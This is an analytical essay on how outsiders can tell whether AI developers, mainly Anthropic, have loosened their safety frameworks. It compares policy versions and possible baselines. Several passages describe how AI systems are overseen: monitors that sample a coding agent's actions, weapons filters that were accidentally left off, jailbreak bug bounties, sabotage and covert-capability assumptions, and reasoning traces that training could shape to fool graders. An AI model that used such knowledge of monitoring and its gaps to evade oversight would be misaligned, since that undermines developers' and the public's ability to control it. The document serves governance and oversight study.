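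Anthropic took several steps outside its policy on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision.

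Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. According to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

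Version 3.4 allows all of this, since under it Anthropic remains free to take precautions the policy does not require. But the policy includes neither the higher standard for pretraining nor the 14-day wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the measures as first steps that the company hoped "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic could shorten the wait to seven days, or drop it, without amending its policy.

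## Do vague thresholds and discretionary wording make change screening impossible?

Screening a developer's revision to its framework means checking whether the new text permits conduct that the old text ruled out. That check seems useless if the old text ruled out almost nothing.

### The case that they do

Suppose a framework includes the sentence "We will take further precautions as appropriate." The developer decides which precautions are appropriate, and may decide that none are. Changing the sentence to "We may take further precautions", or deleting it, therefore gives the developer no more freedom than it already had. If the whole framework were worded this way, no revision could loosen it.

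A vague threshold such as "significantly help" must rule out something, but the developer interprets what that is. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls. If a developer can always choose whichever reading lets it release its next model, the threshold permits as much as the phrase "as appropriate" does. The developer then has little reason to revise the text, because it can get the same result by reinterpreting it, and an outsider who screens revisions will find none.

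In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures, Mowshowitz writes that he takes risk thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act on an obviously risky model that technically stays below the threshold. If he is right on both counts, a threshold's wording is a poor guide to what a developer will do.

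The argument is sound for a clause that permits everything, since no revision can loosen such a clause. Its weak step is assuming that a threshold permits whatever the developer wants because the developer interprets it.

### Final interpreters and what the words permit

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an argument of the same form in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some lawyers had held that the law is whatever the courts decide, because nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart compared the courts to the official scorer in a game. The players cannot overturn the scorer's rulings, but the scorer still has a scoring rule to apply and can apply it wrongly. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer announces. A framework that its author interprets is like the first game as long as its words have some settled meaning.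 Because the author is also bound by the framework, it will probably make more mistakes in its own favour, but others can still recognise them as mistakes.

Hart accepted that the first game can turn into the second if the scorer ignores the rule often enough. Mowshowitz's prediction suggests that AI developers have not reached that point, because a company that could read its threshold however it liked would never need to modify it.

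Hart also explained how a vague rule can have settled meaning. In a 1958 article, he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but people can argue about bicycles and roller skates. Amending the rule to allow cars would obviously loosen it, even if nobody had settled whether it covers bicycles.

A change from a number to an adjective is harder to judge. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in whether they are given their content before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is set before anyone drives, whereas a court decides what counts as "excessive speed" after the driver has been on the road. Lawmakers may reasonably prefer a standard when they cannot foresee the circumstances, which is often the case in frontier AI. But a court is independent of the driver, whereas a developer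 that replaces a number with an adjective leaves the decision to itself, at a time when it will know which model it wants to release.

### A test for loosening

The following test is new here. Its parts come from the philosophy of vagueness, and no regulator or developer has adopted it.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine set out a theory known as supervaluationism. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but one could draw the line in many acceptable places. On Fine's theory, a vague statement is true if it is true wherever one acceptably draws the line, false if it is false in all those places, and otherwise neither. Some statements about borderline cases are still true. Suppose Tom is a borderline case and Sam has less hair. "Tom is bald" is neither true nor false, but "if Tom is bald, so is Sam" is true, because no acceptable line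 puts Tom on the bald side and Sam on the other.

The same idea works for comparing two texts. An outsider lists the admissible readings of the vague words. For each reading *r*, let *O*(*r*) be the conduct that the old text permits and *N*(*r*) the conduct that the new text permits. There are three verdicts:

- The revision is a clear loosening if, on every reading, *N*(*r*) includes everything in *O*(*r*) and something more.
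- It is a clear tightening if, on every reading, *N*(*r*) leaves out something in *O*(*r*) and adds nothing.
- Otherwise it is undetermined, unless the two texts permit exactly the same conduct on every reading, in which case it is only editorial.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test "every model regularly", then revises this to "every major model regularly". The revision clearly loosens the promise even though "regularly" is vague. Whether the word means monthly or yearly, the developer no longer has to test minor models that often.

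This works only if the outsider reads "regularly" the same way in both texts. Someone who read it as "yearly" in the old version and "monthly" in the new one could make the revision look like a partial tightening. The same rule applies to Fine's example of the bald men, where one has to use the same cutoff for baldness for both Tom and Sam.

A revision that makes several changes at once may be looser in one respect and stricter in another. The outsider should then test each change separately, as with the hypothetical drug label under which patients would be tested more often but taken off treatment later.

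The test also depends on which readings count as admissible, which is also vague. Philosophers have raised the same objection against Fine. A developer could try to avoid being found to have loosened its framework by proposing a strange reading under which nothing changed. Two restrictions limit this. A reading has to fit how competent people use the word, so "substantially" cannot mean 1 per cent. And if one reading gives a clause some effect and another gives it none, the outsider should prefer the first, as courts usually do with contracts and statutes. People can still disagree about whether a particular reading is admissible, but that is easier to settle than whether a framework is "weaker".

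### Running real revisions through the test

Between February and August 2025, xAI changed a statement of what it "would" do into a statement of what it "may" do. If "would" expressed a promise, the February text committed xAI to act, and the August text allows it to do nothing. If "would" was only a forecast, neither version bound the company. The second restriction excludes the forecast reading because it makes the February text empty, so the revision is a clear loosening. xAI could still insist on that reading, but it would have to concede that its original policy contained no promise on this point.

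The change also affects later screening, because a move to discretionary wording is visible only when the developer makes it. If xAI now deleted the sentence, the test would show no loosening, because "may" had already permitted everything.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to an acceleration of "e.g. 2x" over the rates of 2020–2024. The company later changed the wording to "substantially accelerating". Whether this tightened or loosened the threshold is undetermined, because "substantially" has more than one reasonable reading. If it means at least 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, the revision is a tightening, since a model that raised the pace of progress to 1.8 times that rate would be above the new threshold but below the old one. If it means at least 3 times, the revision is a loosening, since a model that raised the pace to 2.5 times would be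 below the new threshold but above the old one.

The gap between 1.5 and 3 matters in practice because a company with a measured acceleration of 2 would have crossed the threshold if it is read as 1.5, but would be well short of it if it is read as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, though METR used a different starting period from Google DeepMind's.

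The "e.g." makes Google DeepMind's revision look a little worse. If 2x was an example of an acceleration that counts, the old threshold was at or below 2x, so deleting the example either left the threshold unchanged or allowed it to rise, which would loosen it.

### Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a government's influence. In what Anthropic called a minor revision, version 2.2 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

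The revision is a clear loosening, even though "sophisticated" is vague. The old exclusion covered only people who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised, while the new one covers anyone who is either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anyone highly sophisticated is also sophisticated, wherever one draws the line, so the new group contains all of the old one. It also contains others, such as a skilled engineer who wants to sell a model and has no government connections. Anthropic argued in the changelog that its threat models "do not warrant protection against either group", which it would hardly have needed to do if the old policy had already excluded such people implicitly.

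### Anthropic's promise about acceptable risk

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". It does not give a number for "acceptable". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer promises to keep risks below acceptable levels regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic may now go ahead with a model that adds to a high level of risk across the industry if it explains why the benefits justify doing so.

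Suppose "acceptable" meant a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year. The old text ruled out deploying a model with a higher risk than that, and the new text sometimes permits it. The same holds if "acceptable" meant one in a thousand. Nothing changed only if every risk was acceptable, which would make the old promise empty. This is the best counterexample to the claim that vague frameworks make screening impossible, because an outsider can tell that the company loosened the commitment even though the old policy's central term was extremely vague.

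The same rewrite removed a threshold. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold two weeks after Anthropic had determined, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports every three to six months whether or not a model crosses a threshold, which is stricter. The requirement for what the reports contain is looser, because they have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks but do not have to show that the risks are acceptable. The test can only classify these two changes if it is applied to each separately.

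### Three definitions of automated research in five months

Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed twice more. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could "compress" two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, specified the rate of progress.

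Productivity would probably double before progress did, so on the productivity reading version 3.1 raised the threshold and loosened the policy. On the other reading, this edit changed nothing. But version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the rate of progress in 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress in 2018–2024 ran at 1 unit a year, so that the old threshold was 2 units a year. If Anthropic would now expect 1.3 units a year without significant help from AI, the new threshold is 2.6. If it would expect 0.8, the new threshold is 1.6. Version 3.1 also added a second way to meet the threshold, which is to have models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. It is therefore undetermined whether the changes together loosened or tightened the policy.

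On its policy page, Anthropic wrote that the two updates in the April revision did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the changelog, it described them as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made two more edits. Let *c* be the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In version 3.1 the pace of progress had to reach

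2*c*,

and in version 3.4 it has to reach

2 × max(*c*, *f*).

The new threshold is at least as high as the old one whatever the values of *c* and *f*, because the larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them. The other edit concerned whether progress would speed up further if the trend continued. In April it was enough that this "could" happen, but since July it has to seem "likely", which is a stricter condition because something can be possible without being likely. The new threshold is therefore harder to meet on every reading. Since meeting it triggers duties, such as an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, the July revision is a clear loosening.

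For example, suppose progress would have slowed from 1 unit a year to 0.5 without AI's help, but AI has kept it at 1. The pace is then double what Anthropic would have expected, which meets version 3.1's threshold if the trend could lead to greater acceleration. Under version 3.4, the pace has to reach 2 units a year. Anthropic discusses this situation in the changelog and explains that it did not want a constant or slowing pace to count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. That reason is sensible, and the new wording may fit the danger better, but it is still looser than the old wording.

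Small differences in definition can decide the outcome. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, just below the policy's threshold of 2. A baseline 1.5 per cent lower would have brought it to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met even the July version of the threshold, so the looser wording delayed that finding only briefly, if at all.

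### The verdicts together

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This revision is a clear tightening because the company can no longer refuse such a review or pick the reviewers alone.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered only weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new version is stricter on this point because comparable damage is enough. But a model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team, and now it has to be able to replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording considers only that one route to a weapon. A model that could replace a leading specialist, but only for weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross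 the new threshold but not the old one. A model that helped with comparably deadly weapons by some other route would cross neither.

| Revision | What varies between readings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025: "would" becomes "may" | Whether "would" was a promise | Clear loosening, if it was |
| Google DeepMind: "e.g. 2x" becomes "substantially accelerating" | Whether "substantially" means 1.5x or 3x | Undetermined |
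| Anthropic, version 2.2: excluded insiders | Who is "sophisticated" | Clear loosening |
| Anthropic, version 3.0: promise to keep risk acceptable | How much risk is "acceptable" | Clear loosening |
| Anthropic, version 3.1: automated research | What has to double, and compared with what | Undetermined |
| Anthropic, version 3.2: the trust's power over reviews | Nothing that matters | Clear tightening |
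| Anthropic, version 3.3: novel weapons | How to weigh stricter and looser parts | Undetermined unless split |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: automated research | The sizes of the two baselines | Clear loosening |

These eight are not a random sample, so the table cannot show how often developers loosen their frameworks. Anthropic appears six times largely because it publishes each version with a changelog and usually a marked-up copy. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They warned that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when a developer does not log or explain its changes.

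The table shows that vagueness alone rarely prevents a verdict. "Sophisticated" and "acceptable" are both vague, but the revisions kept those words and changed something else. Vagueness becomes a problem when a developer changes the vague term itself, as Google DeepMind did.

### A loosening in two steps

Undetermined revisions can hide a loosening if outsiders compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a developer starts with a threshold of 2x, changes it to "substantially accelerating", and a year later changes that to 3x. The first change is undetermined, as shown above. So is the second, because "substantially" might have meant 1.5x, in which case the threshold has risen, or 3x, in which case it hasn't changed. But comparing the third version with the first shows a clear loosening, from 2x to 3x. Someone who screens a framework therefore needs to keep the last version that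 gave a number, as well as the latest one.

Clear verdicts can be combined more reliably across revisions. If two successive revisions each permit more than the version before on every reading, the final version permits more than the original on every reading, provided that the words keep the same meaning throughout.

An undetermined verdict need not stop the procedure either. Screening only decides which changes need a closer look, so a cautious screener can send for review every revision that is not clearly editorial or clearly a tightening. The drug-labeling rule has much the same effect, since a company that wants to replace one vague instruction with another cannot safely use the faster route. But sending too much for review causes problems, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found when its staff's strict reading of the old rule caught trivial changes.

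### When is a new test a new policy?

Vague wording can also make it unclear whether anyone has changed the framework. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy, in which it described a problem with its tests of how well a model could work on its own. The policy specified certain tasks as placeholders. Anthropic replaced them with others that it believed better measured the intended benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but it did not update the policy. It then noticed that one could read the policy as requiring an update whenever the company changed the tasks.

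On one reading, the tasks were part of the baseline, and Anthropic had departed from it without following its own procedure. On the other, the baseline was the two-to-eight-hour benchmark, and the tasks were only a way of measuring it. Anthropic's policy didn't settle which reading was right, so nobody could say whether there was a change to screen. The nuclear rule avoids this doubt because it has a separate criterion for changes of method. The new tasks may well have been better, but a nuclear operator may need the regulator's approval even for a better method.

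In version 2.0, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by no longer specifying the tests in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. According to Anthropic's changelog, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. But because the tests were no longer in the text, a comparison of versions would not show a later change to them.

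The other two lapses in the review were also easy to find because the policy's terms were exact, and Anthropic then relaxed or removed several of those terms. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold margin in computing power. Anthropic found that its methods could not give confident estimates of such a buffer, and version 2.0 replaced the figure with more general requirements. It also extended the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility.

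### Vague words in nuclear and aviation rules

Licensed industries also rely on vague words. A nuclear operator needs approval if a change makes an accident "more than minimally" more frequent, and an aircraft change is minor if it has no "appreciable" effect on weight. Defenders of vague frameworks can argue that if those industries can manage with such words, perhaps AI developers can too.

The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the vague word describes the size of a change in the aircraft rule but the threshold itself in Google DeepMind's case. Suppose an aircraft part weighs 4.0 kilograms in the approved drawings and a manufacturer wants to fit one that weighs 4.3. The difference is exactly 0.3 kilograms, and people can disagree only about whether that is appreciable. Google DeepMind's new threshold has no exact value, so people cannot tell whether it rose or fell, let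 alone judge the size of the change.

Even with decades of practice, the nuclear industry could work with a vague test for changes but not with a vague baseline. The old change rule used the phrase "margin of safety" without defining it, and operators and the regulator argued for years over what it meant. In 1999 the Commission dropped the phrase but kept the word "minimal" in the test.

The test for loosening, by contrast, applies fairly exact terms to a vague baseline. The terms are fairly exact because one set of permitted conduct either includes another or does not. Because the baseline is vague, the test often returns "undetermined" where an engineer would return a number. It also cannot measure the size of a loosening. Under the test, dropping the promise to keep risks acceptable and excluding a few more insiders from a security standard are equally clear loosenings.

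Developers could make screening give a clear answer for more revisions while still using some vague adjectives. Anthropic's footnote gives hundreds as an example of a "small number" of specialists, which rules out many readings. Publishing a decision about a specific model also helps, much as a court's ruling on one driver helps clarify what "excessive speed" means. But each time a developer rewrites a threshold, its earlier decisions become less useful because they applied the old wording.

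### Loosened commitments and increased risk

A verdict of loosening means the developer has more freedom than before, which can happen without any rise in risk. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard, it gave reasons to think the danger would hardly change. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for defeating the filters than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the model.

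These reasons may be right, but to check them, an outsider would want to know how many employees could copy a model, how likely one of them is to do so, and how often attackers defeat the filters. Neither version includes this information. Similarly, Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. If so, withdrawing the promise about acceptable risk could reduce the danger. A reader who compares the texts can see that Anthropic withdrew the promise but can't tell from them whether its argument is correct.

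Risk can also rise while the text stays the same. A developer may train a much more capable model under the same policy, or attackers may learn to defeat filters that used to stop them. Screening revisions to the text would miss both.

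## Which documents could serve as the baseline for an AI safety framework?

An outsider needs a baseline for the models and safeguards themselves to notice that a model has become more dangerous or that a filter has stopped working. At least six kinds of document might help. The table shows how well each meets the six properties of a usable baseline. Frontier developers so far have only fragments of the documents in the last three rows, so those rows describe what such documents could offer.

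| Candidate | Identified | Specific | Complete for its purpose | True to practice | Backed by an analysis | Accepted by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text, frozen at a version | Yes | In places | No, it leaves out most details of the safeguards | Unknown from the text alone | Barely | No |
| Account of practice, such as a Risk Report | Yes | In places | Partly | Mostly, with known lapses | Yes | Outsiders have reviewed parts |
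| Safety case for one model | Yes | On claims more than numbers | For one model and one kind of risk | Until the model or its use changes | Yes | Outsiders have reviewed parts |
| Risk tolerance with paired indicators | Yes | Yes | Only for what the indicators measure | If the developer keeps measuring | Needs one | Not if the developer sets it alone |
| Pre-approved plan for changes | Yes | Yes | Only for the planned changes | If every update passes its tests | Yes | Yes |
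| Outside standard | Yes | Varies | Only for the minimum | Unknown without an audit | Varies | An outsider writes it but may never examine the developer |

### The framework, frozen at a version

Any version of a framework can serve as a fixed baseline. Comparing later versions with it shows which promises the developer has loosened, but it shows much less about the safeguards. In an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic explains that it used to list the controls each future capability level would require, but found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. That may be a sensible way to write a policy, but readers need another source to find out which controls exist.

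### Accounts of actual practice

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model. The card describes the model's tests and safeguards around the time of release. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a stated date.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises that when a Risk Report describes safeguards that are in place or planned for the near future, it will either keep its later practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. This resembles the nuclear rule on the facility "as described" in the final safety analysis report (FSAR), because in both cases the organisation's later conduct is compared with its own earlier description.

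The main difference is that a nuclear operator must evaluate a change that screening flags before making it, and sometimes needs permission, while Anthropic can keep its promise by reporting a change after making it. Anthropic also decides which changes are noteworthy and which would significantly raise the risk.

Anthropic reports sooner than a nuclear operator, which may take up to 24 months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report at least every six months, and each report's coverage date can be at most 30 days before publication. A noteworthy change made just after one coverage date should therefore become public within about seven months.

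The promise also applies only to safeguards, whereas the nuclear rule covers methods of evaluation too. Anthropic could therefore adopt a more lenient way of estimating risk without departing from any safeguard it had described. A careful reader might still notice the new method by comparing two reports.

Such a comparison reveals more when the description is exact. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly exact about who could use its models without the filters against chemical and biological weapons. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and government customers on classified networks could have as many as Anthropic had the capacity to serve. The report also described Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid outsiders up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) that worked across the whole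 subject. On average, more than 100 hackers took part each month. If Anthropic later cut the maximum reward to $5,000, anyone could see the change by comparing the two descriptions.

But the public text does not give the share of harmful requests that the filters miss. Anthropic redacted one whole section on its safeguards and one item in its list of recent changes. The redactions may be justified, because attackers might well have learned something from the removed text, but they leave outsiders with less to compare.

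The August report described more exactly how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes it at length, one monitor checks a 25 per cent sample of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an action with real consequences. If Anthropic cut the sample to 10 per cent, outsiders could recognise the change as a weakening without knowing anything else about the monitor.

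### What Anthropic has reported

Some of the departures Anthropic has disclosed were deliberate. In May 2025 it described "offline monitoring", in which classifiers check conversations after they take place. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. A reader can compare the two descriptions and judge the reason for the change.

The most serious departure was an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, because a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, and roughly 50,000 people had access.

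Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search for harmful biological content in everything these people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

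The February report had the same weakness as a thin FSAR. In it, Anthropic described regular tests that sent identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud providers to check that the filters blocked the same content everywhere. These tests could not have found the gap because they did not cover the feedback platforms. Anthropic also wrote that if the filters went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as worse than a period in which a jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare, but by then the filters had been off for the contractors for about nine months.

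In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have called the gap a "de facto" change, because practice had never matched the description.

The public knows about this gap, which counts in favour of Risk Reports, but Anthropic found it itself and chose how to describe it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic itself said that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

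Anthropic also had an instance of its Mythos 5 model check part of the August draft against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model's review described that part as candid and largely faithful. But the review criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. An outsider using the August report as a baseline would still be missing that incident.

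### A safety case for one model

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a certain model, offered to the public with certain filters, will not help novices build biological weapons. It breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions and the conditions of use. Anyone who wants to change the model, the filters or the customers can then look up which claims and assumptions the change affects.

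Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage comes close to this. In February, Anthropic listed the assumptions on which it expected the argument to apply to future models, and for each one gave signs that it might have failed. Four of them were roughly as follows.

| Assumption | Sign that it may have failed |
|---|---|
| New models cannot defeat the existing safeguards | A dramatic gain in subtle harmful action, such as a score above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a test of carrying out hidden harmful tasks |
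| People take part in critical safety research | A model does nearly all the work in some critical function, and no expert routinely reviews it closely |
| Stealing a model's weights is difficult | A model of similar ability manages to extract them |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last, or an equivalent jump in its initial training |

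These signs work much like the nuclear rule's criteria. If Anthropic gave a new model four times as much reinforcement learning as the last one, the assumption about gradual progress would stand, but at six times as much, Anthropic would have to review the old argument before relying on it again.

The argument may soon be out of date, however. In February it concerned Claude Opus 4.6. By April Anthropic had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, and in August the company used the jump between the two models as its example of a large jump. An outsider might therefore have to compare successive safety cases rather than check a series of changes against a single case.

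Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument as eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they could not do much harm without being detected. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

Numbering the claims makes it easier to see which ones a new problem affects. Part of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let this reasoning influence the rewards in some of its training, including 5.1 per cent of the episodes for Mythos Preview. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. A reader can trace the accident's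 effect to Claim 1 and then to the claims that depend on it.

It is harder to say how much the accident should change the conclusion. The claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and Mowshowitz doubts that "low" or "very low" risk has a strict definition. In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". That may have been prudent, but it means the rating does not follow from the claims alone.

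The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* points out that the August report's arguments about the other two risks, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, are also less formal. So there is less of a safety case against which to compare a change to the weapons filters.

Outsiders have begun to check these arguments. Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), an early version of the format, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR staff also reviewed the August argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing,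 and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had much more data and was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. These reviewers could publicly disagree with Anthropic, as METR did over the early warning threshold. But Anthropic did not need their agreement to continue, whereas a nuclear operator cannot get a licence amendment if the regulator rejects its analysis.

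### A risk tolerance with paired indicators

A developer could also state how much risk it accepts and work backwards to the safeguards it needs, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes. Because nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, the paper suggests translating the accepted risk into pairs of indicators, one measuring how dangerous a model's capabilities are and the other measuring how well the safeguards work.

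Let *k* be the capability score, *s* the safeguard score, *R*(*k*, *s*) the estimated risk and *T* the tolerance. The safeguards a model needs are then

*s*\*(*k*) = the smallest *s* for which *R*(*k*, *s*) ≤ *T*.

Suppose the risk analysis requires a filter to stop at least 95 per cent of a standard set of attacks if the model scores below 50 on a biology test, and at least 99 per cent if it scores higher. A developer whose model scores 45 may replace a filter that stops 98 per cent with one that stops 96. But if the developer keeps the 98 per cent filter and releases a model that scores 55, it breaches the limit. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the breach, because the framework has not changed.

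Anthropic already publishes numbers for the capability half of such a pair. Its February report describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, give or take 13 points, which is about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for its ASL-3 protections. Given the margin, the true ratio could have been above or below 2.8, and Anthropic applied the protections anyway. It had not repeated the trial on Opus 4.6, the stronger model and the report's main subject.

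For the safeguard half, the policy gives no such numbers.

The overall risk is much harder to estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August estimate for novel weapons multiplies three probabilities: a 1–10 per cent chance that a given group tries to make one, a 1–10 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20 per cent chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, within a decade. For one group, the product is anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The overall estimates he mentions run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. A change that doubled the risk would not be detectable within a range that wide. In practice, an outsider would have to rely on the paired indicators to detect changes, and the tolerance would mainly explain why the developer set those indicators where it did.

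Critics also object to letting developers choose the tolerance. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that societies used democratic deliberation to settle how much risk to accept from nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks but let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the everyday risks people already accept.

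Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with AI in the military and critical infrastructure. They contend that AI companies are setting their own tolerances there and justifying this by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. They also accuse the field of "safety revisionism", meaning that it borrows terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering and weakens their meanings.

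Their argument is a good reason not to treat a developer's own number as accepted. A company that chooses its tolerance can also raise it, whereas a nuclear operator can't decide for itself that a "minimal" increase in dose is 20 per cent of the remaining margin instead of 10. The argument is a weaker reason not to publish a number at all. Even if the number had no democratic authority, outsiders could still see the developer loosen it.

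### A pre-approved plan for future changes

Regulators can approve some future changes to a medical device in advance, together with the tests each change must pass. A similar plan might let an AI developer replace its filters at any time, as long as each new filter stopped at least as many attacks as the one it replaced.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap looks a little like a device maker's change plan, because it contains dated goals and a record of changes to them. To meet its red-teaming goal, Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that get past its weapons filters and compared it with the bug bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, 2026. After meeting the goal, it moved the original wording to an archive. But the Roadmap lists improvements Anthropic hopes to make, whereas a device maker's plan lists the changes the maker is allowed to make and the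 conditions for making them.

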